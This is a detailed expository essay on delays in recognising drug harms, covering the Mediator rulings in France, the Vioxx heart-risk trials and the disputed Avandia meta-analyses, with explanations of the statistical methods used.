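On 29 September 2009 the national committee judged the risk unacceptable. Servier argued for keeping the drug on sale, with prescribing limited to specialists and regular heart scans for patients. The agency instead suspended Mediator from 30 November, mainly on the basis of REGULATE and the Brest study, and withdrew it permanently in July 2010. The suspension came 10 years and 9 months after the Marseille report and 14 and a half years after the inquiry opened in May 1995.

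### What the courts decided

In March 2021 a Paris court convicted Servier of aggravated deception and of involuntary manslaughter and injury. It fined the company €2.7 million and gave Jean-Philippe Seta, its former second-in-command, a four-year suspended prison sentence. Le Quotidien du médecin reports that the court found Servier had enough information from 1995 to recognise that Mediator could kill. The judges acquitted the company of defrauding the health insurers and held that too much time had passed to convict it of obtaining the drug's licence by fraud.

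The court also convicted the medicines agency and fined it €303,000 for having "seriously failed" in its duty to police health risks, according to pharmaphorum's *Servier facing €431m penalties in new Mediator judgment*. The agency did not appeal, but prosecutors, six Servier companies and some of the victims did.

The appeal judgment of December 2023 was harsher. The Cour d'appel de Paris (2023) upheld the convictions for deception and manslaughter and reversed the lower court on the other two charges. It ruled that Servier had knowingly hidden Mediator's effect on appetite from the start, and had therefore obtained the drug's licence and every renewal up to 2007 by fraud. Because the insurers had paid for Mediator as a metabolic drug, the court ordered Servier to repay them €415.6 million, on top of €9.2 million in fines. Seta received a four-year sentence, with one year to be served at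 home with an electronic tag.

The appeal judges called the effect on appetite weak but indisputable. The inspectors had called it "very powerful", but they were referring to animals. The judges relied on studies in people going back to 1968, some of which had recorded substantial weight loss, according to the extracts published by the French drug bulletin Prescrire. The judges also pointed out that doctors who specialised in weight loss were prescribing Mediator for that purpose and that Servier knew it.

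At the first trial, Servier's representative told the court that the company had misjudged the risk and had not taken the necessary measures in time, but he repeatedly pointed to the agency's responsibility, Le Quotidien du médecin reports. During the appeal, the defence argued that there was no convincing evidence of the scale of the risk until 2009. After the December 2023 judgment, Servier called the conviction "disputable" in *Mediator trial* and announced a further appeal to the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for criminal and civil cases. The judgment was therefore not yet final.

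Servier and the judges disagree partly about how much evidence creates a duty to warn. Good measurements of the risk arrived only in 2009, but the appeal court held that Servier should at least have told the agency, doctors and patients about a risk of pulmonary hypertension from 1995 and of valve disease from 1997, and should have recommended limits on the drug's use. The Cour de cassation had taken a similar view in a separate civil case, in which a patient won €7,650. It held that a suspicion backed by serious documentation obliged the company to warn people, even without proof that the drug did harm.

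Deciding whether Mediator injured a particular person remains difficult, even though the general risk is now clear. By Servier's count (2026), French civil courts had received 1,183 claims by the end of July 2026. Judges or court-appointed experts had examined 993 of them and attributed the illness to Mediator in 263. Another 10,241 people had applied to the national compensation office for medical accidents. The civil figures come from the defendant and include people whose illness had nothing to do with the drug, but they suggest why a regulator who waits for certainty about individual cases may wait a very long time.

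### The reform and a later case

France changed its system in response. A law of December 2011 replaced the medicines agency with a new one, the ANSM, and required companies to disclose payments and gifts to doctors. The law also let the ANSM demand studies of drugs already on sale. In 2018 the ANSM and the health insurance fund set up EPI-PHARE, a joint unit that uses the national insurance data to study the safety of medicines.

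EPI-PHARE fills a gap. The insurance study of Mediator used records that the fund had already collected for other purposes, and a permanent unit can start such a study without waiting for an outsider to raise the alarm. The power to demand studies would have been useful in 2001, when Servier proposed a trial that apparently never happened. But it could also delay action, since the old agency spent much of the following decade asking for studies while the drug stayed on sale. A stronger right to ask will not prevent this unless the agency also sets a deadline and decides what it will do if the results are late.

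A later case suggests that the new system is better at measuring a harm than at reacting to the first reports of it. Cyproterone acetate is a hormone treatment that can cause meningiomas, which are usually benign tumours of the membranes around the brain. French surgeons had described a possible link by 2008. Strict rules on prescribing and brain scans came only in 2018 and 2019, after a study of the insurance data showed how large the risk was. The delay after the surgeons' reports was about ten years, close to the delay for Mediator counted from 1999.

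The new rules, however, had a large effect. Le Courrier de France's *Produit de santé défectueux* (2026) reports that 95 women had operations for meningiomas linked to the drug in 2017 and only seven in 2021, although the drug stayed on the market throughout. Unlike the 2007 restriction on Mediator, these rules reached doctors and patients directly.

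## Randomised trials: Vioxx, 1999 to 2004

The first strong evidence against Vioxx came from a trial that Merck ran to show that the drug was easier on the stomach than older painkillers such as naproxen. Those painkillers block two related enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain and inflammation, but blocking COX-1 weakens the stomach's defences and can lead to ulcers and bleeding. Vioxx acts almost entirely on COX-2. The FDA approved it in 1999 based on trials that lasted three to six months and enrolled patients at low risk of heart disease, as Karha and Topol (2004) recount in *The sad story of Vioxx, and what we should learn from it*.

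Bombardier, Laine and colleagues (2000) describe the stomach trial, VIGOR, in *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen*. Between January and July 1999 they enrolled 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis in 22 countries and randomly assigned them to naproxen or to 50 mg of Vioxx a day, twice the highest dose approved for long-term use. Half the patients were followed for nine months or more. Ulcers, bleeding or similar events occurred in 56 patients on Vioxx and 121 on naproxen, a relative risk of 0.5 (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 0.6).

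Heart attacks were more common on Vioxx (0.4%) than on naproxen (0.1%). The paper gave the relative risk as 0.2 because, for this one result, it compared naproxen with Vioxx instead of Vioxx with naproxen. The relative risk for Vioxx compared with naproxen is 4.25, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 17.4, according to the Canadian medical journal CMAJ. That corresponds to 17 heart attacks on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen. Three more heart attacks in the Vioxx group, missing from the paper but known to the FDA, raise the ratio to 5.

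Even the published VIGOR results did not clearly justify withdrawing Vioxx. Patients on Vioxx had 21 fewer serious stomach complications than those on naproxen (16 against 37), but 13 more heart attacks. Death rates were similar, at 0.5% on Vioxx and 0.4% on naproxen.

### Did Vioxx cause heart attacks, or did naproxen prevent them?

Both explanations had some biological basis. COX-1 helps blood platelets clump together, so naproxen might protect the heart by blocking it, as aspirin does. COX-2 helps the body make prostacyclin, which widens blood vessels and discourages clots, so Vioxx might do harm by reducing prostacyclin. VIGOR's designers had foreseen that patients on naproxen might have fewer heart attacks and strokes. They had independent committees check these events for a later pooled analysis but did not plan a separate analysis within VIGOR.

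The difference in heart attacks between the groups could mean that Vioxx had no effect on the heart and naproxen prevented about three-quarters of the heart attacks its users would otherwise have had (13 of 17), or that naproxen had no effect and Vioxx roughly quadrupled the number. Both drugs could also have contributed, as could chance, since the naproxen group had only four heart attacks. A placebo group would have separated these possibilities by showing how many heart attacks similar patients had on neither drug, but few doctors would leave people with rheumatoid arthritis without an anti-inflammatory painkiller for most of a year.

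Merck favoured the naproxen explanation. According to *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)* (Langton, Hankey and Eikelboom, 2004), regulators in Australia and elsewhere accepted it. Bombardier and colleagues also pointed out that 38% of the heart attacks occurred in the 4% of patients who should have been taking aspirin because of earlier heart trouble or strokes. Among the other patients, the difference between the drugs was not statistically significant. But the paper's percentages imply that these patients had only about nine heart attacks on Vioxx and four on naproxen, which is too few to rule out a large increase.

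*Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (Jüni, Nartey and colleagues, 2004) pooled eleven studies of ordinary patients that tested the naproxen explanation, and found that people taking naproxen had about 14% fewer heart attacks (relative risk 0.86, interval 0.75 to 0.99). Studies funded by Merck found more protection than the others. A 14% reduction is far too small to account for the difference in heart attacks in VIGOR. However, ten of the eleven studies appeared in 2002 or later, so in 2001 the naproxen explanation was doubtful but not yet refuted.

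Merck had the VIGOR results in March 2000, three months before the FDA did. The FDA took the results to an advisory committee in February 2001, and the label warning followed in April 2002, two years after Merck learned of them. Merck continued to defend Vioxx, and on 7 September 2004 it faxed Australian doctors a letter to reassure them about the drug's heart safety, Langton and colleagues report. Three weeks later, on 30 September, it withdrew Vioxx worldwide.

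### The trial that ended sales

The withdrawal followed another trial, APPROVe, whose main purpose was to test whether Vioxx could prevent polyps, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. It enrolled people who had already had a polyp removed and did not expect to need regular painkillers, so the researchers could give half of them a placebo. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005) report the heart results in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*. From February 2000, they assigned 1,287 people to take 25 mg of Vioxx a day and 1,299 to take a placebo, for three years.

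Heart attacks, strokes and other events caused by clots occurred in 46 people on Vioxx and 26 on placebo, a relative risk of 1.92 (confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11). There were 21 heart attacks on Vioxx and 9 on placebo. Naproxen could not explain this difference, because the comparison group was not taking it. Ten people died in each group. The outside safety board and the steering committee recommended stopping the trial about two months early, and Merck withdrew the drug the day the trial ended.

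Langton and colleagues put the increase at 16 heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients treated for up to three years. They thought it might be higher in people with inflammatory arthritis, who already tend to have a higher risk of heart disease.

### Whether the risk began only after 18 months

Bresalier and colleagues originally reported that the extra risk "became apparent" after 18 months. This mattered for the delay as well as for the lawsuits against Merck. If the drug was safe for 18 months, most people who took it briefly had come to no harm, and the earlier, shorter trials could not have revealed the problem. The claim rested on these figures, in which a patient-year is one patient followed for one year:

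| Period | Events on Vioxx (per 100 patient-years) | Events on placebo (per 100 patient-years) | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 0–18 | 22 (1.33) | 20 (1.13) | 1.18 (0.64–2.15) |
| Months 19–36 | 24 (1.71) | 6 (0.38) | 4.45 (1.77–13.32) |

The confidence interval for the first 18 months extends to 2.15, so the data were compatible with a doubling of risk from the start. Much of the later difference between the groups also came from the placebo group, where the event rate fell by two-thirds while the rate on Vioxx rose only modestly. Taking a placebo for 18 months should not protect the heart, so chance probably exaggerated the change.

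Bresalier and colleagues had supported the claim with a statistical test of whether the relative risk stayed constant over time. The P value was 0.01, meaning that if the relative risk were constant, a change at least this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. But the analysts had used time in the test, and their plan called for the logarithm of time. In June 2006 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a correction, quoted in the blog post *A big Vioxx "oops" from the New England Journal of Medicine* (Errors and Omissions, 2006). The planned test gave a P value of 0.07, which is not statistically significant. The journal deleted the statements that risk increased after 18 months.

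The correction removed the evidence for a safe period but did not prove that harm began early. The journal's statistical consultant concluded that the data could not show a shorter course to be safe, according to NEJM Clinician (2006), but its editor, Jeffrey Drazen, said that the actual harm occurred much earlier, CBS News reported. Prakash (2006) notes in *Medical Journal Issues Vioxx Study Correction* that the correction undermined a key part of Merck's defence in court. Merck stood by the original results, according to The Pharma Letter.

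The original analysis also left out events that happened more than two weeks after a patient stopped treatment, and 32% of the Vioxx group stopped early, compared with 25% on placebo. High blood pressure was one of the main reasons for stopping Vioxx. If patients who reacted badly to the drug stopped taking it and had heart attacks more than two weeks later, the analysis would have missed those heart attacks. HealthDay reported that when the follow-up data were included, the two groups' results began to diverge at about four months, though the difference was not significant. The final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), reported 59 events on Vioxx and 34 on placebo, and found no substantial change in relative risk over time. The risk therefore probably began early, but APPROVe had too few events to establish when.

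### Could anyone have proved the harm in 2001?

After the withdrawal, two groups of researchers combined the results of Merck's trials in date order to see when the harm would have become visible. Jüni and colleagues used published papers and FDA files on 18 trials in people with arthritis or back pain. By the end of 2000, there had been 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients in these trials. The relative risk for Vioxx was 2.30 (interval 1.22 to 4.33), and it was almost the same a year later. They concluded that Vioxx should have been withdrawn several years earlier.

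That conclusion depends heavily on VIGOR. Before its results entered the analysis, the other trials had 16 heart attacks among 5,193 patients and no sign of a difference, and VIGOR added 24 more heart attacks. The relative risk was 2.93 in trials against naproxen, 1.55 against other painkillers and only 1.04 against placebo, as one would expect if naproxen protected the heart. Jüni and colleagues thought these differences were due to chance, because a test for them was not significant (P = 0.41). But the placebo comparison had a confidence interval of 0.34 to 3.12, too wide to show whether Vioxx raised the risk compared with placebo. The evidence against the naproxen explanation came mainly from separate studies of naproxen users, most of which did not yet exist in 2001.

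Joseph Ross and colleagues (2009) avoided this difficulty by leaving naproxen out. They pooled individual patient records from all 30 of Merck's placebo-controlled trials, which enrolled 20,152 people. They counted deaths from any cause and clot-related events, such as heart attacks and strokes, that the trial doctors reported.

| Data available by | Relative risk (95% interval) | P value |
|---|---|---|
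| December 2000 | 2.18 (0.93–5.81) | 0.07 |
| June 2001 | 1.35 (1.00–1.96) | 0.05 |
| April 2002 | 1.39 (1.07–1.80) | 0.02 |
| September 2004 | 1.43 (1.16–1.76) | below 0.001 |

Harlan Krumholz of Yale, a co-author, said the data could have revealed "marked safety problems" as early as 2000, according to Claims Journal's *Researchers Say Vioxx Makes Case for Disclosure of Drug Safety Data* (2009). The table supports a weaker claim, because the estimate for December 2000 was too uncertain to rule out that the drug was harmless, and it fell sharply within six months. The result for June 2001 was borderline.

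Testing the data repeatedly weakens the borderline result further. An analyst who tests a harmless drug once, at the usual threshold of 0.05, has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Testing at four evenly spaced points as the data accumulate raises the chance of at least one false alarm to about 13%. A common correction for four tests requires a P value below about 0.018 each time. The June 2001 P value is above that threshold, the April 2002 value is just above it, and the September 2004 value is well below it, though the 2004 value includes data from APPROVe.

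A Merck spokesman told MDedge that the study used "flawed methods" and reached the wrong conclusions. In a letter that The Irish Times published as *'Nothing is more important than patient safety'*, the company objected that the analysis contained no new data and that its authors were paid consultants to lawyers suing Merck. The authors had all been paid for work on behalf of plaintiffs, as they disclosed in Mount Sinai's *Trial Data Conclude That Cardiovascular Risks Associated with Vioxx Could Have Been Identified Sooner*. Those payments are a good reason to check their choices closely, but Merck's studies need the same scrutiny. The APPROVe paper had twelve authors, of whom five were Merck employees and most of the others had received consulting fees from the company.

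There was real disagreement about which events to count. In November 2004 Merck's chief executive told a US Senate committee that, before APPROVe, the combined trials had shown no difference from placebo in confirmed heart events, according to HCPLive. "Confirmed" meant that a panel of specialists had reviewed the case. Ross and colleagues included unconfirmed events, which are less reliable but more numerous. In APPROVe, including them made little difference to the ratio between the two groups. Doctors reported serious clot-related events in 77 patients on Vioxx and 44 on placebo, of which the panels confirmed 46 and 26. But requiring confirmation removed about 40% of the cases, so a smaller set of trials could easily fail to reach statistical significance even if the drug was harmful.

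The placebo trials and VIGOR were separate pieces of evidence, and neither proved the harm in 2001. Naproxen might explain the large difference in VIGOR, but it could not explain the smaller difference in the placebo trials. Anyone who had both sets of results would have had good reason to warn doctors before April 2002 and to find out quickly how large the risk was.

Only Merck could do this fully. Outside researchers did not have all the trial data at the time, according to HealthDay's *Vioxx Problems Known Years Before Recall*, and Ross and his colleagues obtained the records through the lawsuits. Merck did pool its trials in 2001, covering more than 28,000 patients, and reported no significant increase compared with placebo. But in April of that year, an internal analysis of two trials in people with Alzheimer's disease or memory problems had found about three times as many deaths on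 Vioxx as on placebo. *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease* (Psaty and Kronmal, 2008) found that Merck did not make this result public promptly.

### Why nobody ran a heart trial

In 2001 the cardiologists Debabrata Mukherjee, Steven Nissen and Eric Topol called for a trial designed to measure the heart risk of Vioxx and similar drugs. VIGOR had no placebo group, so they compared its Vioxx patients with people taking a placebo in heart disease prevention trials. The yearly rate of heart attacks was 0.74% on Vioxx and 0.52% on placebo. This was weak evidence, because VIGOR's patients had rheumatoid arthritis, which itself raises the risk of heart attacks, but it was a reasonable argument for a proper test.

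According to Karha and Topol, who were among Merck's strongest critics, the company replied that the evidence was flawed and that no such trial was necessary. The FDA did not require one, although until 2007 US law gave it little power to order a trial of a drug already on sale. Merck instead monitored heart events in trials it was running for other reasons, including APPROVe. This was cheaper and gave a placebo comparison, but evidence about heart risk then depended on the timetable of a polyp study in people at fairly low risk.

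A dedicated trial might have been much faster. If 8,000 people, about as many as in VIGOR, had taken either Vioxx or a placebo for a year, about 60 on Vioxx and 31 on placebo would have had an event at the rates in APPROVe. A trial of that size would detect such a difference more than 80% of the time. VIGOR took about 14 months from the first enrolment to the results, so a similar trial that began in early 2001 could have reported in 2002, though it would have missed the harm if the risk really began only after 18 months.

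Recruiting for a placebo-controlled trial of Vioxx's heart risk would have been harder than for VIGOR. People in pain would not have accepted a placebo for a year, and people without pain would have had little reason to take a drug suspected of causing heart attacks. A comparison with another painkiller would have avoided the first problem but brought back uncertainty about the other drug's effect on the heart. Doctors would also have been most reluctant to enrol patients who already had heart disease, whose risk mattered most.

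Merck also had a commercial reason not to hurry. Vioxx brought in about $2.5 billion a year, and the company was already telling doctors that the drug was safe for the heart. A reassuring result would have added little to that message, while a bad one could have ended sales. Within weeks of the withdrawal, Pfizer announced a large heart-safety trial of its competing drug, Celebrex. The results came out in 2016, twelve years later.

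## Pooled analyses that disagreed: Avandia, 1999 to 2020

Vioxx left the market after a placebo-controlled trial in which clot-related events were nearly twice as common on the drug. No Avandia trial produced such a clear result. The evidence came from dozens of trials, most of them too small to show an effect on heart risk on their own, and from one large trial with a weak design. Researchers who pooled these trials reached different conclusions, partly because they had different data and partly because they counted and combined rare events differently.

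The FDA approved Avandia in 1999 because it lowered blood sugar. Nissen (2013), in *Rosiglitazone*, points to two warnings in the small studies done before approval. Avandia raised LDL cholesterol, which contributes to heart disease, by an average of 18.6%. Patients taking it also had more heart problems caused by poor blood supply, with a hazard ratio of 1.8 (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 3.6). A hazard ratio is similar to a relative risk but allows for how long researchers followed each patient.

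European regulators turned Avandia down in 1999 but licensed it in 2000. According to the review *Thiazolidinediones*, they also asked for the long-term trial of its effects on the heart that became RECORD. Annual sales peaked at about $3.3 billion in 2006 (Wallach, Wang and colleagues, 2020, *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data*), about three years before RECORD ended.

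### The 2007 analysis

Nissen and Wolski published *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death* in 2007, before RECORD had finished. They had no access to patients' records, so they took totals from FDA documents, GlaxoSmithKline's online trial registry and two large published trials, DREAM and ADOPT. They screened 116 trials and found 48 that had a randomised comparison group and lasted more than 24 weeks. They excluded six in which there were no heart attacks or cardiovascular deaths, leaving 42. At least 26 of these had never been published in a journal.

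| Outcome | Avandia (15,560 patients) | Comparison (12,283 patients) | Odds ratio (95% interval) | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 86 | 72 | 1.43 (1.03–1.98) | 0.03 |
| Cardiovascular death | 39 | 22 | 1.64 (0.98–2.74) | 0.06 |

The heart attack result was statistically significant, and the result for cardiovascular death was just short of significance. The odds ratio for death from any cause was 1.18, with a confidence interval of 0.89 to 1.55.

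Adding up the columns in the table is misleading because the trials divided their patients differently. The totals give a slightly lower heart attack rate on Avandia (86 in 15,560) than in the comparison groups (72 in 12,283). But ADOPT, which was long enough for many patients to have heart attacks, had twice as many people in the comparison groups as on Avandia, while the smaller trials had few heart attacks and put most of their patients on Avandia. A meta-analysis avoids this problem by comparing the two groups within each trial before combining the results.

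Nissen and Wolski acknowledged that most of the trials were not designed to study the heart, that few used a central panel to check diagnoses, and that the definitions of a heart attack were unavailable. They asked GlaxoSmithKline to give independent academics its patient-level data, the records of each trial participant.

### Trials with no heart attacks

Many of the trials had no heart attacks in one of the groups, and some had none in either. An odds ratio divides the odds of a heart attack in the drug group by the odds in the comparison group, so it is infinite if only the comparison group had none and undefined if neither group had any.

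Nissen and Wolski used the Peto method, which works even when one group in a trial had no heart attacks. For each trial, the analyst calculates how many of the heart attacks would be expected in the drug group if the drug had no effect (E) and subtracts this from the number that occurred there (O). The analyst also calculates the variance (V), which measures how much O would vary by chance. The logarithm of the pooled odds ratio is the sum of O − E over all the trials, divided by the sum of V.

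A common alternative is a continuity correction, which adds a small number, usually 0.5, to each of the four counts (patients with and without a heart attack in each group) in any trial where one of them is zero. The simplest option is to leave such trials out. The table shows the results of all three methods for hypothetical trials that each have 400 patients on a drug and 200 in a comparison group.

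| Trial | Heart attacks (drug v comparison) | Odds ratio, Peto method | Odds ratio, adding 0.5 | Odds ratio, leaving out trials with a zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 v 1 | 1.46 | 1.50 (nothing added) | 1.50 |
| B | 1 v 0 | 4.48 | 1.51 | left out |
| C | 0 v 0 | no weight | 0.50 | left out |
| All three | 4 v 1 | 1.83 | 1.25 | 1.50 |

In trial B, two-thirds of the patients took the drug, so E is 2/3 of a heart attack, O − E is 1/3 and V is 2/9. Dividing 1/3 by 2/9 gives 1.5, which is the natural logarithm of 4.48. In trial C, O − E and V are both zero, so the trial adds nothing to either sum. The Peto method therefore in effect excludes trials with no events in either group.

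In trial C, which had no heart attacks, the correction adds half a heart attack to each group. The drug group is twice as large, so its rate looks half as high, and the trial counts as evidence that the drug protects the heart. The smaller Avandia trials also had larger drug groups, so the same problem applies to them. Statisticians can avoid it by scaling the added amounts to the size of each group. Trial C then gives an odds ratio of 1, and the pooled figure rises to 1.60 (weighted, like the 1.25, by the standard Mantel-Haenszel method).

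Statisticians disagree about whether trials like C belong in the analysis at all. These trials contain no information about whether a drug raises or lowers the risk relative to the comparison group. But they show that the event is rare, which matters to a patient who wants to know the chance of being harmed. The Peto method left more than half of the 48 trials out of the calculation for cardiovascular death, as *Exact Inference for Common Odds Ratio in Meta-Analysis with Zero-Total-Event Studies* (2023) points out, and statisticians were still proposing new ways to include them 16 years later. The problem is also common. *Exact Inference for Random Effects Meta-Analyses for Small, Sparse Data* cites a survey in which 30% of drug safety meta-analyses had at least one study with no events in one group.

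### How a few events could change the result

The published confidence interval for heart attacks implies that the Avandia group had about 13 more than the Peto method predicts for a harmless drug. An excess of just under 12 would not have been statistically significant. Removing one heart attack from the Avandia side of an evenly divided trial lowers the excess by only 0.5, because the expected number also falls by 0.5. So if about three of the 86 Avandia patients recorded as having heart attacks had not had one, the interval would have included 1.

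In August 2007, a group of critics reanalysed the trials using methods that included trials with no events. They estimated the increase in cardiovascular deaths at between 17% and 51%, compared with the original 64%, NEJM Clinician reported.

In the fullest check, *Rosiglitazone*, Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009) found 12 more trials without heart attacks or cardiovascular deaths, for a total of 54. To include them all, they used the risk difference (one group's rate minus the other's), which can be calculated even when both rates are zero. The increase in heart attacks was no longer significant (P = 0.06), and the increase in cardiovascular deaths was not significant either (P = 0.16).

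However, another reasonable choice made the drug look worse. In some trials, the comparison patients took a different diabetes drug, so the groups differed in more than Avandia. When Friedrich and colleagues kept only the trials, or parts of trials, in which Avandia was the sole difference, both heart attacks (P = 0.01) and cardiovascular deaths (P = 0.03) were significantly more common with Avandia. In those trials, the risk of a heart attack was 0.21 percentage points higher with Avandia (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.41), or about one extra heart attack for every 476 patients.

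The results also depended on which heart attacks were counted. Another 2007 meta-analysis used only the four trials that lasted at least a year and found 42% more heart attacks on Avandia (P = 0.02). It included only serious heart attacks from one trial and only those that led to hospital admission from another. When Friedrich and colleagues recounted the heart attacks by Nissen and Wolski's rules, using only confirmed events from RECORD, the P value rose to 0.07.

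Almost all of these estimates were above 1, whatever the method. The argument over significance made the analyses seem to disagree more than they did. Most were compatible with a moderate increase in heart attacks, and many were also compatible with no increase.

### RECORD

The RECORD trial, which was supposed to settle the question, enrolled 4,447 people with type 2 diabetes who were already taking one of two older drugs, metformin or a sulfonylurea. Half added Avandia, and the other half took metformin and a sulfonylurea together. The trial was open label, meaning patients and doctors knew who was taking Avandia.

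After the Nissen and Wolski analysis appeared, RECORD's investigators published interim results in July 2007, about 3.75 years into follow-up. *Rosiglitazone Evaluated for Cardiovascular Outcomes* (2007) reported more heart failure on Avandia (hazard ratio 2.15, confidence interval 1.30 to 3.57) and no sign of extra deaths. The investigators judged the data insufficient to determine whether the drug raised the risk of heart attacks.

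The final results came in 2009, after an average follow-up of 5.5 years. *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* gives a hazard ratio of 0.99 (0.85 to 1.16) for the main outcome, death or hospital admission from cardiovascular causes, and 1.14 (0.80 to 1.63) for heart attacks. The main result was reassuring, but the findings did not refute Nissen and Wolski, because their estimate of 1.43 lies inside the interval for heart attacks.

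The main outcome also combined different harms. Heart failure was about twice as common on Avandia, so the other cardiovascular events included in the outcome were presumably rarer. Avandia may have prevented some of them, or chance may explain the difference. Knowing which drug a patient was taking could also have influenced whether a doctor sent the patient to hospital or reported an event.

RECORD had few events. An editorial published with the interim results called the rate "exceptionally low" and said the investigators had probably missed some, according to *Rosiglitazone, marketing, and medical science* (2010). Seven of the interim report's eight authors were paid consultants to GlaxoSmithKline, and the eighth was an employee.

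In 2010 Thomas Marciniak, who led a team of medical reviewers in the FDA's cardiovascular and renal division, examined the trial. According to HealthDay, he concluded that it was "inadequately designed and conducted to provide any reassurance" about Avandia's heart safety and that its data suggested an increased risk of heart attacks. He wrote that he would have rejected the design as "inappropriate and biased" if anyone had asked him beforehand (Medical Xpress, 2010).

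His objection to the design is especially strong because RECORD was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that a drug is not much worse than the alternative. Careless record-keeping tends to make the two groups in a trial look more alike. This helps a drug pass a non-inferiority trial, but in a trial meant to show that a drug works it tends to hide the benefit, so the sponsor has a reason to prevent it.

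### What the Duke researchers could repair

The FDA required GlaxoSmithKline to have RECORD's events re-examined. Reviewers at the Duke Clinical Research Institute reassessed them using both the original definitions and new ones that the FDA had drafted (Mahaffey, 2013). Medical Xpress (2013) reported that the reviewers found no increased cardiovascular risk and that the original results hardly changed.

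This dealt with one of the main suspicions, that the first reviewers had classified events in Avandia's favour. It was most convincing for deaths, which are hard to overlook. An FDA reviewer wrote that "no stone was left unturned" in the work on deaths, according to Journal Watch (2013). Another presentation to the FDA's advisers in June 2013 reported no convincing evidence of manipulation, deliberate or otherwise, according to MDedge.

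But Duke could not recover heart attacks that nobody had recorded, or undo decisions that doctors had made while knowing which treatment a patient was receiving. The FDA reviewer who praised the re-examination also thought that RECORD's design "irreparably hampers" its ability to measure the risk definitively. Nissen objected in an interview with NEJM (2013) that GlaxoSmithKline had supplied the files while facing lawsuits over the drug, so Duke could judge only what the company gave it. Marciniak made a similar complaint and argued that the FDA itself should have sent the data. BioCentury's *FDA defends RECORD data* (2013) reports that senior FDA officials rejected his concerns.

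### Warnings, restrictions and their removal

The FDA's decisions followed this sequence:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2001 and 2006 | Warnings about heart failure |
| May 2007 | Safety alert after the Nissen and Wolski analysis |
| Later in 2007 | Boxed warning about a possible risk of heart attacks |
| September 2010 | Restriction to patients whose diabetes other drugs could not control |
| November 2013 | Order to remove the limits on prescribing and dispensing |
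| December 2015 | End of the REMS |

The restrictions came three years and four months after Nissen and Wolski's paper and more than 11 years after the first hints in the pre-approval trials.

About 600,000 Americans were taking Avandia when the FDA announced the restrictions on 23 September 2010. FDA commissioner Margaret Hamburg expected the number to fall "very, very significantly", according to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA to limit access to diabetes drug Avandia* (2010). Europe suspended the drug, while under the REMS American patients could eventually get it only from specialist mail-order pharmacies.

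The FDA also halted TIDE, a trial it had required in 2007 to compare Avandia directly with pioglitazone, the other drug of the same type. The agency had a good ethical reason, since half the patients would have been taking a drug it now considered a last resort. But halting the trial ended the best chance of learning whether doctors should prefer one drug to the other.

In November 2013 the FDA said that the RECORD results "do not confirm the signal" from 2007 and that its concern was "considerably reduced" (American College of Cardiology, *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia*, 2013). The agency still required the manufacturers to train doctors on what was known about the heart risks. It ended the REMS two years later, explaining that the companies had provided the training and that monitoring had found no important new information (FDA, 2015).

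### Patient-level data and the 2020 analysis

In 2013 GlaxoSmithKline launched a system for outside researchers to apply for patient-level data. Wallach and colleagues used it to obtain usable records from 33 Avandia trials with 21,156 patients. They could then look for heart attacks in each trial's list of side effects instead of relying on the company's totals.

Earlier meta-analyses had included 29 of these trials. The patient-level data contained more heart attacks than the company's summaries in 26 of them, and fewer cardiovascular deaths in five. For years, statisticians had used unreliable counts as they argued over how to treat the few events in each trial.

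These were the main results from the 33 trials, with RECORD left out because its data included a period of observation after the randomised trial:

| Outcome | Avandia (11,837 patients) | Comparison (9,319 patients) | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 122 | 80 | 1.54 (1.14–2.09) |
| Heart attack | 147 | 133 | 1.17 (0.92–1.51) |
| Cardiovascular death | 15 | 10 | 1.15 (0.55–2.41) |
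| Any of these, or death from another cause | 274 | 219 | 1.33 (1.09–1.61) |

Avandia clearly increased heart failure, and RECORD also had more cases on Avandia (119) than in the comparison group (61). The effect on heart attacks remained uncertain. Wallach and colleagues tried many combinations of data and method, and their estimates ranged from 1.07 to 1.30, with most of the confidence intervals including 1. The Peto method gave a significant result for the 33 trials (1.30, confidence interval 1.02 to 1.67), but adding the trials that had only published totals lowered the main estimate to 1.09.

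That lower figure may not be more accurate, because many of the added trials were small and poorly reported. Wallach and colleagues also suggest that, after 2007, researchers may have avoided enrolling people at high risk of heart disease, which would have made any harm more difficult to detect.

Better data therefore lowered the estimate for heart attacks but did not rule out a harm worth avoiding. In 2008, in response to the Avandia dispute, the FDA issued guidance that developers of new diabetes drugs had to show before approval that the upper end of the confidence interval for serious cardiovascular events was below 1.8. If it was above 1.3, the FDA could require another trial after approval. The upper end for heart attacks on Avandia was still 1.51 after two decades, though the comparison is loose because the guidance covered several kinds of event combined rather than heart attacks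 alone.

A later analysis suggests that even the 2007 interval was too narrow. Nissen and Wolski had assumed that Avandia multiplied the risk by the same factor in every trial. Röver, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events*, let the factor vary across 54 trials and got wider intervals and generally lower estimates for serious cardiovascular events. Larger trials tended to show larger effects, and the new method gave those trials less weight.

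Röver and colleagues also noticed that the dropout rate was higher among comparison patients than among Avandia patients in 66% of the trials. Patients who leave a trial early are observed for less time, so fewer of their heart attacks are likely to be recorded. Because Nissen and Wolski counted patients rather than time in the trial, the difference in dropout rates could have made Avandia look worse than it was.

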